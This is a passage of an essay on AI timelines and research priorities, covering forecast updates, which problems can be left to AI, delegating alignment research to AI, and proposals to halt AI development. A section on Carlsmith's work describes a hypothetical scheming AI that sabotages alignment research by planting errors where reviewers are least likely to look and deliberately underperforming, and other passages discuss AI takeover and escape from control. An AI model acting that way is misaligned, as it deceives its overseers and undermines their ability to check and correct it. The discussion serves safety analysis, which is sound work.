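All these calculations need a probability for each date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people's probabilities are too concentrated, and that the usual debate over whether AI will come soon or late is a mistake. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, and nobody can say which of them is right. Many also give very wide ranges. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known believers in early arrival, gave 2030 as his median date for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, but he also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. He put the probability of arrival at 28% for the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would leave out nearly two-thirds of the probability.

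Ord's median estimate for when transformative AI will arrive is 2038. He is 80% confident that it will take between 3 and 100 years. Because the range is so wide, he thinks "we don't know" is a better answer than any single year.

Ord warns governments against using uncertainty about when the danger will arrive as an excuse. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because it may stay quiet. Governments also can't wait until they know more, because by then it would probably be too late for all but the crudest measures. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little to prepare for the possibility that the danger from AI will come early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be making the opposite mistake by betting on an early date.

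Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish, and for people to act on. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book still has 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. New research fields, PhDs and careers in government also take years to produce results. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

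The 80% covers only the chance of being too late. Ord notes that direct work on safety is also worth more now because fewer people are doing it than will be later, and that this can matter more than the deadline. The world may also change before a slow project is finished. If AI arrives in 2035, other companies may lead the field, the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, and unemployment may have made people much keener to regulate AI. Ord therefore advises people with long plans to rely less on current company and government leaders and to consider ideas that couldn't work today. They should also avoid predictions that will discredit them if AI comes late.

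### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the prominent group of forecasters that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, started 2026 by moving its dates back. In January it expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and gave 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By spring Kokotajlo, a member, had brought his median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them than in March.

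Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even 35% is above both thresholds from Cotton-Barratt's models.

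The forecasters' most important evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR combined many tests into one score and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, by about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR also guessed that AI itself now causes about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the forecasters' conclusion that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

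That figure could easily be wrong. METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and METR called the 80% a guess. If the two numbers were 1.3 and 50%, AI would be making progress only 1.15 times as fast. As 凤凰网 points out, the public report also omits the evidence for one of its main findings, that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast from August, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. The model may have been wrong, as the forecasters believe, but such a surprising result is also some reason to doubt the measurement.

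Still, forecasts this short may not be exaggerated. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened over 18 months and found that most people had expected too little. In a survey from December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70–90% as fast as in its scenario. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most rightly expected no large effects on employment or output by now. This matters for Ord's deadline because transformative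 AI may come some time after AI first outperforms experts.

The group's forecasts moved by several years in ten months, so anyone who had planned around one of them would have had to start again. But the errors Todd found were mostly in one direction. It makes sense to treat the November forecast as a strong reason to put more probability on the next two years, while keeping a good deal on the 2030s and later.

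The table compares three invented projects under two forecasts. In the broad one, transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving within a year, 20% within five years and 45% within ten, which is close to Ord's view. In the short one, the chances are 40%, 80% and 90%. A project does no good if transformative AI arrives before the project produces results.

| Project pays off after | Good done if in time | Broad forecast | Short forecast | Equal weight on both |
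|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 2.85 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 years | 10 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.25 |

Someone who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely should choose the ten-year project. It has only a 10% chance of producing results in time if the short forecast is right, but it would do so much more good than the others if the broad forecast is right that it has the highest average. Cotton-Barratt's argument can reverse this choice. If the one-year project does three times as much good under the short forecast, because hardly anyone else has time to help, its average rises to 4.1 and it ranks first.

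The value of the future may also depend on when AI arrives. A smaller reduction in the risk of an AI takeover can do more good if a better future would follow, and *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that the difference in value between futures after early and late arrival may be considerable. Suppose a project lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if AI comes early and by 1 point if it comes late. If the future is worth 40 units after an early arrival and 100 after a late one, the project gains 0.8 units in the early case and 1.0 in the late case, despite reducing the risk by half as much in the late case.

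A field can put some people on each project, preferably those suited to it, instead of choosing one row of the table. Someone who could have a senior government job in eight years doesn't have to give up on it just because others are right to hurry.

Lifland and colleagues recommend postponing the deadline, which none of the three projects covers. They don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, so they want the whole industry to pause or slow down, followed by an international agreement. If they are right, campaigning for a pause is urgent, because a pause agreed in 2029 would come too late. Campaigning now would be worth much less if such AI is still fifteen years away and the campaigners lose credibility by warning of 2027.

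### Was the 2014 advice right?

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett of the Effective Altruism Forum featured Ord's twelve-year-old essay and asked readers whether the movement should have put more into community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One reader, Mjreard, was wary of questioning what had been a marked success, but thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the biggest problems and had several times drawn people and energy away from successful recruiting. Ulf Graf wished it had worked more closely with the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages students to choose useful careers over well-paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre's answer depended mostly on her view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. Three comments from members of the movement are too few to settle the question, and all of them came before the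 November forecasts.

A rough calculation shows how the advice depends on when AI arrives. Suppose ten people in 2014 could either do research every year until AI arrived, or spend ten years growing their group and then turn to research. At 20% growth a year, the group would have 62 people by 2024.

| AI arrives in | Research from the start (worker-years) | Growth for ten years, then research (worker-years) |
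|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 110 | 62 |
| 2027 | 130 | 186 |
| 2040 | 260 | 992 |

If AI were to arrive in 2040, as Ord's survey suggested, growing the team first would clearly have been the better choice. It would still be better if the danger arrives in 2027, although the larger team would have only three years to work. Nearsightedness strengthens the case for growth, because researchers in 2014 didn't know that the most capable AI would be language models. Cook once guessed that only 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, and research from 2014 had to remain useful through a similar change.

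Growth of 20% a year is plausible, since Cook estimated that effective altruism's money grew by 21% a year between 2015 and 2022. But much of that growth was lost when FTX collapsed. If the team had similarly lost half of its 62 members, it would do 93 worker-years of research by 2027, fewer than the 130 it could have done by starting in 2014.

The calculation also treats every worker-year as equally valuable, which makes growth look better than it is. If returns are logarithmic, the first few worker-years on a problem are worth far more than the last few, and when research requires a long sequence of steps, adding people later can't make up for a late start. A team that only recruited would have had no research if AI had arrived in 2023. Ord never proposed that, and the early research he allowed for was more valuable than his reasons for it suggest, because it also protected against his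 forecasts being wrong. Under his timetable, the decade for concentrating on growth ended in 2024.

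## Which problems can be left for more capable AI to solve?

In 2014, Ord wanted to put off some research because later researchers would know more. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested leaving many questions to better-equipped successors, whether human or machine, and working on the ones that can't wait for them.

According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom treats a discovery as making information available earlier. If someone proves a theorem 16 years before anyone else would have, and having the proof is worth 1 unit a year, the discovery is worth 16 units. It is worth only 6 if a superintelligence would have found the proof after six years. But if people must know how to control superintelligence by 2030, and would otherwise find out in 2031, learning it two years earlier is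 worth everything that depends on that control. Two years would hardly matter for the theorem.

Bostrom concluded that effort should move from timeless questions, including many in mathematics and philosophy, to those that need answers before an intelligence explosion. He quoted a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. One member of the reading group thought Bostrom was wrong about philosophy, because the hardest questions in the book are about what people mean by value. Bostrom's rule allows for this, since a philosophical question is no longer timeless once people need the answer to build superintelligence safely.

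Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, also thought it was too early for the safety work, because dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He compared the work to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Pollution might kill many people there in a few centuries, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

That guess about dates now looks wrong. Ng also had a point about tractability, since it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how to build it. But another member of the group replied that people would notice Mars becoming crowded, whereas the point at which safety work becomes possible may be hard to recognise and may come too late. The same member suggested that researchers who think the work is premature should name a sign that would change their minds, such as AI passing a certain test.

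### Mathematics as a test

AI can now solve major open problems in mathematics, so we can ask how much time people gained by solving some of them first. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have as many dimensions as the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this for three dimensions in early 2025, after about a century of work. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a stronger statement that settles Kakeya in every dimension, as 张 (2026) reported in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. A computer-checked version of the proof existed a day later.

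Wang and Zahl's result for three dimensions became a special case of an AI result about a year and a half later, according to 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026). By Bostrom's measure, they brought the answer forward by roughly that long. A proof in 2000 would have brought it forward by 26 years. The closer AI is to solving a problem, the less people gain by solving it first, and someone who starts a five-year project today on a problem that AI is close to solving may gain nothing.

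A year and a half may be too low, because the model learned from human mathematics. Christopher Sogge stated the local smoothing conjecture in 1991, and Larry Guth, Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The AI proof uses a new auxiliary equation, so its main idea was not simply copied, but nobody knows how long the model would have taken without the earlier work. The answer would probably have arrived at about the same time if one mathematician had left the subject in 2014 to work on AI safety, but the model would have had much less to learn from if all of them had left. Bostrom's advice makes sense for the next researcher choosing a subject, but would be risky for a whole field to follow.

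In another case, AI solved the problem before people did. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved that it can, 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Human work still affected the timing, because OpenAI began after hearing rumours about Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who turned out to have solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. AI solved this easier, enabling problem too. OpenAI's agents solved another version of it in about 50 hours, and the company then gave them their own solution to help with Navier–Stokes.

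Waiting can also make answers very cheap. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total is about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, or a few days' to a month's pay for a mathematician. But the model failed on about nine-tenths of the problems, so someone who had left a particular problem to AI would probably still have had no answer.

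Some early work also turns out to rest on a mistake. For nearly 30 years, computer scientists assumed that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with its size. Hundreds of papers used this exponential time hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard. OpenAI's model disproved it on October 16, according to 张. The reasoning in those papers is still valid, but it starts from a false assumption, so their conclusions need new support.

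### Is an answer enough?

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists objected to treating mathematics as a list of questions to answer. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them only a proxy for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a good sign that they had found a new idea. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that too many hurried answers will leave no time for this and stop mathematicians from passing on ideas. Tao added that they had skipped wider consultation because they thought the matter too urgent.

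If they are right, a year and a half is the wrong measure, because people can get the answer without the understanding. There is some evidence for this. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026), mathematicians said the Navier–Stokes solution wasn't teaching them much. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI itself describes its later manuscripts as "raw research data", and it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects practical uses to follow if and when mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

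In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

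The medallists have shown that AI can't do all of mathematics for people, just as nobody can learn a language for somebody else. That alone doesn't make the work urgent, because people could study the new proofs in 2040, but training students can't wait. If a generation stops learning to do research, few people will be left to teach the next one, and recovery could take decades. A shortage of people who can follow a difficult argument would also be dangerous if humans had to judge whether an AI's safety research was sound.

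### The case for leaving everything except alignment

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject a broader version of Bostrom's argument, one that applies to almost every problem that advanced AI will raise. According to this version, alignment is the only problem worth working on now, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse do accept this reasoning for some problems.

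Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence will be aligned. The value of solving some other problem now then depends mainly on whether an aligned superintelligence would solve it in time. If it would do so nine times out of ten, solving the problem now makes a difference only if the AI is aligned and still wouldn't have solved it, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. If the problem is worth 100 units, solving it now is worth 8. But if an aligned superintelligence would solve it in time only once in ten times, solving it now is worth 72. The risk of misalignment reduces the value by a fifth in both cases.

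MacAskill and Moorhouse give drug discovery as an example of a problem that people can largely leave to more capable AI. If AI will soon make it much faster, searching for drugs by hand matters only until then. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and extra work now would produce a cure in 2030. That work would save 200,000 lives if the cure would otherwise arrive in 2050. If AI would find the cure by 2032 anyway, the work would save 20,000 lives, which is still worth a lot.

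### Reasons not to wait

Some problems will arrive before AI can help with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may become able to disrupt public debate before it can help govern AI that does so. People could also use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. Sometimes such a problem can be postponed instead of solved early. Countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would leave time to ask a superintelligence how to divide those systems.

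People can make the decisions that shape a problem well before it arrives. The norms governments are setting today for autonomous weapons may affect how many drones armies build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last important one had hardly changed in nearly 60 years.

Slow institutions are a third reason. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty, and a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make them much faster. Politicians serve terms of several years, company heads often stay as long, and people in both jobs may need years to learn enough to judge the advice that AI gives them. Mosca's sum for encryption has a close relative here. Let a be the number of years until AI can help, w the time it needs to find a solution, h the time people need to put the solution into effect, and d the time until it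 is too late. Leaving the whole problem to AI works only if

a + w + h ≤ d.

Suppose AI will be able to design a good treaty in four years and will need about a month, while governments will need three years to negotiate and ratify it. If governments wait for the design before they start, a treaty that has to be in force in six years will be more than a year late. They could avoid the delay by starting on the human part now. They could agree on who will negotiate and how they will vote, then use AI to settle the details once it is able to.

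Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, and its rival has a 20% chance. They could agree that, whoever wins, the leader will get 80% of the resulting wealth and power and the rival 20%. For most purposes, additional wealth and power are worth less the more you already have, so suppose a share's value is its square root. The leader's share is then worth 0.89, compared with 0.80 for taking its chances, and the rival's is worth 0.45, compared with 0.20. Both do better by agreeing. Once the leader has won, it no longer has a reason to sign, because keeping everything is worth 1 and sharing is worth only 0.89.

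It also has a reason to break any deal it signed earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make binding, and hope AI might help enforce them. The best time for the bargain may therefore be brief, after AI has become good at verifying treaties and before anyone is sure of winning. Diplomats would be much more likely to use that time if they had already worked out the terms.

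Finally, people can work on making AI useful for a problem sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on recent trends, total AI research effort would be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matches human research effort. At that rate, if AI becomes useful for a problem three months sooner, it will have done about 2.2 times as much work on the problem by any given date. Collecting the right data or stating a question clearly might be enough to bring this forward. Officials may also be unable to use the AI when they need it. In early 2025, purchasing and data rules made it hard for British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs to use the best publicly available models.

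Companies are also deciding what kind of advisers these systems will be. An AI might tell politicians what they want to hear, or it might encourage them to question it. If it is instructed to follow both the US Constitution and the President, somebody has to decide beforehand what it should do when the two conflict. And if only a few company leaders have access to superintelligent advice, other people may not benefit much from an aligned AI, even if it could solve a problem for everybody.

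### Four tests

The exceptions suggest four questions to ask before leaving a problem to AI.

1. Will the harm arrive, or will others make decisions that are hard to reverse, before AI can help?
2. Once AI has found a solution, will people have enough time to carry it out?
3. Will the people who control the AI want to use it for this, and will its advice be reliable?
4. How much harm will the problem do while everyone waits?

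Nanotechnology passes the first two tests fairly easily, because it will probably come late in an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little value in preparing for it now, though they would like a few people to become experts in case it affects other problems. Drug discovery passes the first three tests, and the fourth measures what is lost by waiting.

It also makes sense to decide in advance when to stop waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a signal that an intelligence explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The reading group's answer to Ng uses the same idea. A government that has postponed a problem could promise to revisit it when the signal appears, which is harder to put off than a promise to act when the time seems right.

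Several of the tests suggest that the problem of digital minds, AI systems that might have feelings or interests that matter morally, is a poor one to leave for later. Companies may create enormous numbers of these systems before anyone knows whether they can suffer. If there is a 5% chance that a system can, and a company runs 100 million copies for four years, waiting for an answer would mean an expected 20 million years of possible suffering.

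Getting reliable advice from AI is an even bigger difficulty. Companies have a commercial reason to make AI companions that seem to have feelings whether or not they do, and a reason to train other systems to deny having any. An AI's answer about whether it has feelings is weak evidence if its developer trained it to give that answer. Someone who plans to ask a superintelligence about digital minds therefore needs to worry now about how companies train AI to talk about them.

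But much of the subject can wait. Bostrom would probably leave a full theory of consciousness to more capable minds. Rights that governments grant too early could also be hard to take back. If every running copy of an AI had a vote, for instance, most political power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is researching which rights would be desirable and under what conditions. They also suggest minimum standards, such as requiring that sentient AIs can refuse a task for good reasons or say that they want to leave their situation. Such standards seem better than full legal personhood because they would do some good if the systems can suffer and have little downside if they can't.

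Nobody can send self-replicating probes to other stars yet, so working out how to divide 10 billion galaxies fairly can be left to a superintelligence. But governments will probably decide much sooner who owns the minerals in an asteroid, and that decision could become the precedent for everything further out. Mistakes may also be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a settled star system would be comparatively easy to defend, so whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely.

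Only a small amount of work therefore has to be done now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. They also suggest a clause requiring wide international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Such a clause might pass without much argument because so few people care about the subject today, but it might not hold. The existing treaty has lasted for decades partly because nobody had much to gain from breaking it, and a country with a large lead in AI might gain a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that other countries are more likely to step in, while they still can, if a grab for resources is clearly illegal. Making it illegal takes little effort and offers some protection, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

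### Can alignment be left to AI too?

The argument for working only on alignment assumes that people have to do that work themselves, but AI companies could try to hand most of it to AI too. This sounds circular, since they would be trusting AI to tell them how to make AI trustworthy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* and concluded that there is "a real shot" at handing over the work safely.

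Carlsmith avoids this circle by aiming first for an AI that is less than superintelligent but can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP", a term he borrows from the researcher Jan Leike. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the basic version of a product that a new company might launch first. Making such an AI safe should be no harder than making a superintelligence safe, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. So if people could have aligned a superintelligence by themselves, they could also make this AI safe and get its help with the rest. If they couldn't, building it first may be their best chance. Companies already expect to build more capable AI by automating the research first.

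What people can safely hand over depends on what they can check. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | A measurement | Making a model cheat less often on tests |
| Ordinary science | Experiments and predictions | Finding out what goes on inside a model |
| Conceptual work | Thinking and arguing | Judging a plan for making superintelligence safe |

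He is fairly optimistic about the first two. Scientists have a good record of eventually agreeing on which experiments were sound. Companies that want AI to cure cancer or improve their products also have to learn how to judge its research, and safety researchers can use the same methods. But those methods may be developed too late in an intelligence explosion to help much. With conceptual work, people think, argue and form an opinion, but never get to see the right answer. Philosophers have disagreed about some questions for centuries, and safety researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

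When people can't check the work, an AI that means no harm can still mislead them. It may find a way to score well without doing the task, tell researchers what they already believe, or produce something so unfamiliar that nobody can judge it. Checking how the work was produced can help. People trust a colleague's paper partly because they know the colleague was trying to get it right, and tests of an AI's behaviour or studies of its internal workings might provide similar evidence.

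Differences in how well reviewers check results have large effects when a plan relies on many of them. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers mistakenly reject 5% of the correct ones. If they catch 90% of the wrong ones, they accept 855 correct results and 10 wrong ones. A safety plan that relies on 20 accepted results, chosen at random, then has a 79% chance of containing no mistake. If they catch only 30%, they accept 70 wrong results and the chance falls to 21%, even though the AI is equally good in both cases.

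Mathematics in 2026 shows that work is much easier to hand over to AI when people can check it. A computer can confirm every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But as Leech and colleagues point out, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. That is a modest task for the Kakeya conjecture, but it would be most of the problem for a proof that an AI is "safe", because people don't agree on how to define safety formally.

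Carlsmith wants to automate experimental research first and use it to improve how people check everything else. Thousands of AIs could test which methods help people judge difficult work, such as breaking it into small pieces that they can judge separately. They could also study the insides of models on a scale that human researchers never could. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching an alignment MVP won't require big conceptual advances that nobody can test. Soares would probably disagree most with this, since he thinks alignment depends on a theoretical understanding of minds and goals. If Soares is right, people would be worst at checking the work that most needs doing.

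The prospects are worse if the AI is scheming, meaning that it deceives people as part of a plan to gain power. A schemer might deliberately put mistakes into its research or do worse work than it could. In the example above, the wrong results were scattered at random, but a schemer would put them where the reviewers were least likely to look. Carlsmith thought the models of 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first AIs good enough for the job might not be either. If they are, developers could try to detect and prevent the scheming, or use the AI anyway but only for work they can check very thoroughly. He found the last option frightening and would accept it only temporarily.

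Even if AI can be trusted to do alignment research, there may be too little time left to use it. Carlsmith expects any AI capable of escaping human control to also be capable of expert alignment research, so AI should be able to help for some period before it can escape. Suppose that period lasts a year. If a company spends the first nine months collecting examples of good research, setting up tests and deciding who will review the results, it will get only three months of help. If it does this beforehand, it will get the full year. The company would also have to give the AI enough computing power, when it could use the same chips to make its next model more capable.

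## Which AI problem has to be solved first?

Preparing AI to do alignment research is most urgent if the other problems can't be solved until alignment is. Many people who worry about AI would start with a different problem. Some want governments to halt development first, because they think nobody will finish alignment in time. Others would begin by preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, by building AI tools that help people reason and negotiate, or by ensuring that people and AI can do philosophy well. Each answer includes a claim about which problems depend on which, and the dependence is usually weaker than it sounds.

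### Alignment

People who put alignment first think that if developers can't make a superintelligence pursue the goal they choose, it hardly matters whether that goal is to follow their own wishes, obey their country's laws or benefit everyone. On this view, it seems that the question of what to align AI with can be left until alignment is solved, along with questions about digital minds and outer space.

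But passengers can choose a destination while a mechanic repairs the steering. Similarly, people can start working out what AI should be aligned with before they have aligned AI, though they will need aligned AI to benefit from a good answer.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a question can depend on alignment and still be important. Moorhouse has compared an AI takeover to a car accident on the way to a wedding. The accident would ruin all the other preparations, but that doesn't justify spending nearly the whole wedding budget on car safety. A critic answered that car accidents are rare, and proposed a different comparison, in which one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list expect to be a death trap. In that case, the critic argued, the money should go on stopping the mission.

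The disagreement is mostly about how likely a takeover is. Moorhouse compared someone who puts the chance at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. Preventing a takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Other work matters only if there is no takeover, so it is about 0.4 times as important to the first person as to the second (40 ÷ 99). The critic, who put the chance at about 90%, would value other work about a tenth as much as the second person does.

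Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, and people get it only if they align AI and give it good aims. If the chance of alignment is 40% and the chance of good aims is 50%, adding five percentage points to the chance of alignment gains 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 units, and adding five to the chance of good aims gains 2. If the chance of alignment is only 10%, adding five points to the chance of good aims gains just 0.5 units, while adding five to the chance of alignment still gains 2.5. Alignment should then come first, unless the same money would raise the chance of good aims by at least five times as much, which is possible if hardly anyone has worked on good aims.

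There may be little time for either. Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, who expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He thought that the companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its answer twice. According to MIRI's history, its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky realised that such AI might not share human values, and the institute turned to alignment research. MIRI (2024) reported that it began to scale back that research in late 2020 and 2021.

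MIRI's chief executive explained the new strategy in January 2024, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). Bourgon thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The institute's main aims became securing an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and explaining the danger to the public. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. It still paid for a little alignment research.

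Yudkowsky and Soares would put another step between the halt and alignment. They think people aren't clever enough to solve alignment yet, and should first enhance human intelligence, for example by running copies of human brains on computers, so that smarter people can work on the problem. The halt might have to last decades to allow time for this.

The best-known call for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large risks from technology. Its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing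 broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but some of that 95% may have had no opinion or wanted a race with rules.

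In July 2026, Toby Ord argued for a moratorium. He prefers that word to "pause", which suggests development will restart by itself, whereas a moratorium lasts until people decide to end it. Even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He also thinks it would be very hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it. He hasn't decided where to draw the line, which could be a limit on what AI can do, how fast it improves, or how much computing power companies use to automate AI research. He admits that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the line, ready to race when it ends.

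All these proposals assume that what alignment needs is more time. The strongest reply is that a halt also requires research before it can happen. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case at length in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He supports efforts to slow AI down when safety requires it, and objects only to campaigners who would give up technical work on alignment and rely entirely on a ban.

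A halt that limits only computer chips gets weaker over time, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up with a leader who had stopped. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. The halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power might catch up in as little as 17 months or take nearly four years. Progress would probably slow during a halt, since fewer people would be doing the research, but AI systems that do research might speed it up again. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could keep a halt going for at least a few years, but doubts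 that it could last for decades.

Countries also need to see whether their rivals have stopped. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values survival at 100 units if it leads the world, 30 if its rival does and 65 if they share power. If the rival holds back, holding back too is worth 0.9 × 65 = 58.5 units, and rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4 × 30 = 12, and rushing too, in a race that either could win, is worth 31. Each country does best by copying the other, so neither will stop without good evidence that the other has. Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the two superpowers cut bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could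 see them.

Restarting may be harder still. Inside one country, a regulator can read a company's secret plans and decide whether its next model is safe, but an international body would employ people from rival countries, who might pass the secrets home. The October statement also requires scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe, which they can't do until somebody has found a convincing way to show it.

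Governments were still far from a halt in September 2026. That month, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require companies to guarantee, before developing a system, that it will be controllable. Nobody currently knows how to back up such a guarantee, so his proposal also depends on research. One reader of Bourgon's strategy feared that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work.

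### Seizing power with AI

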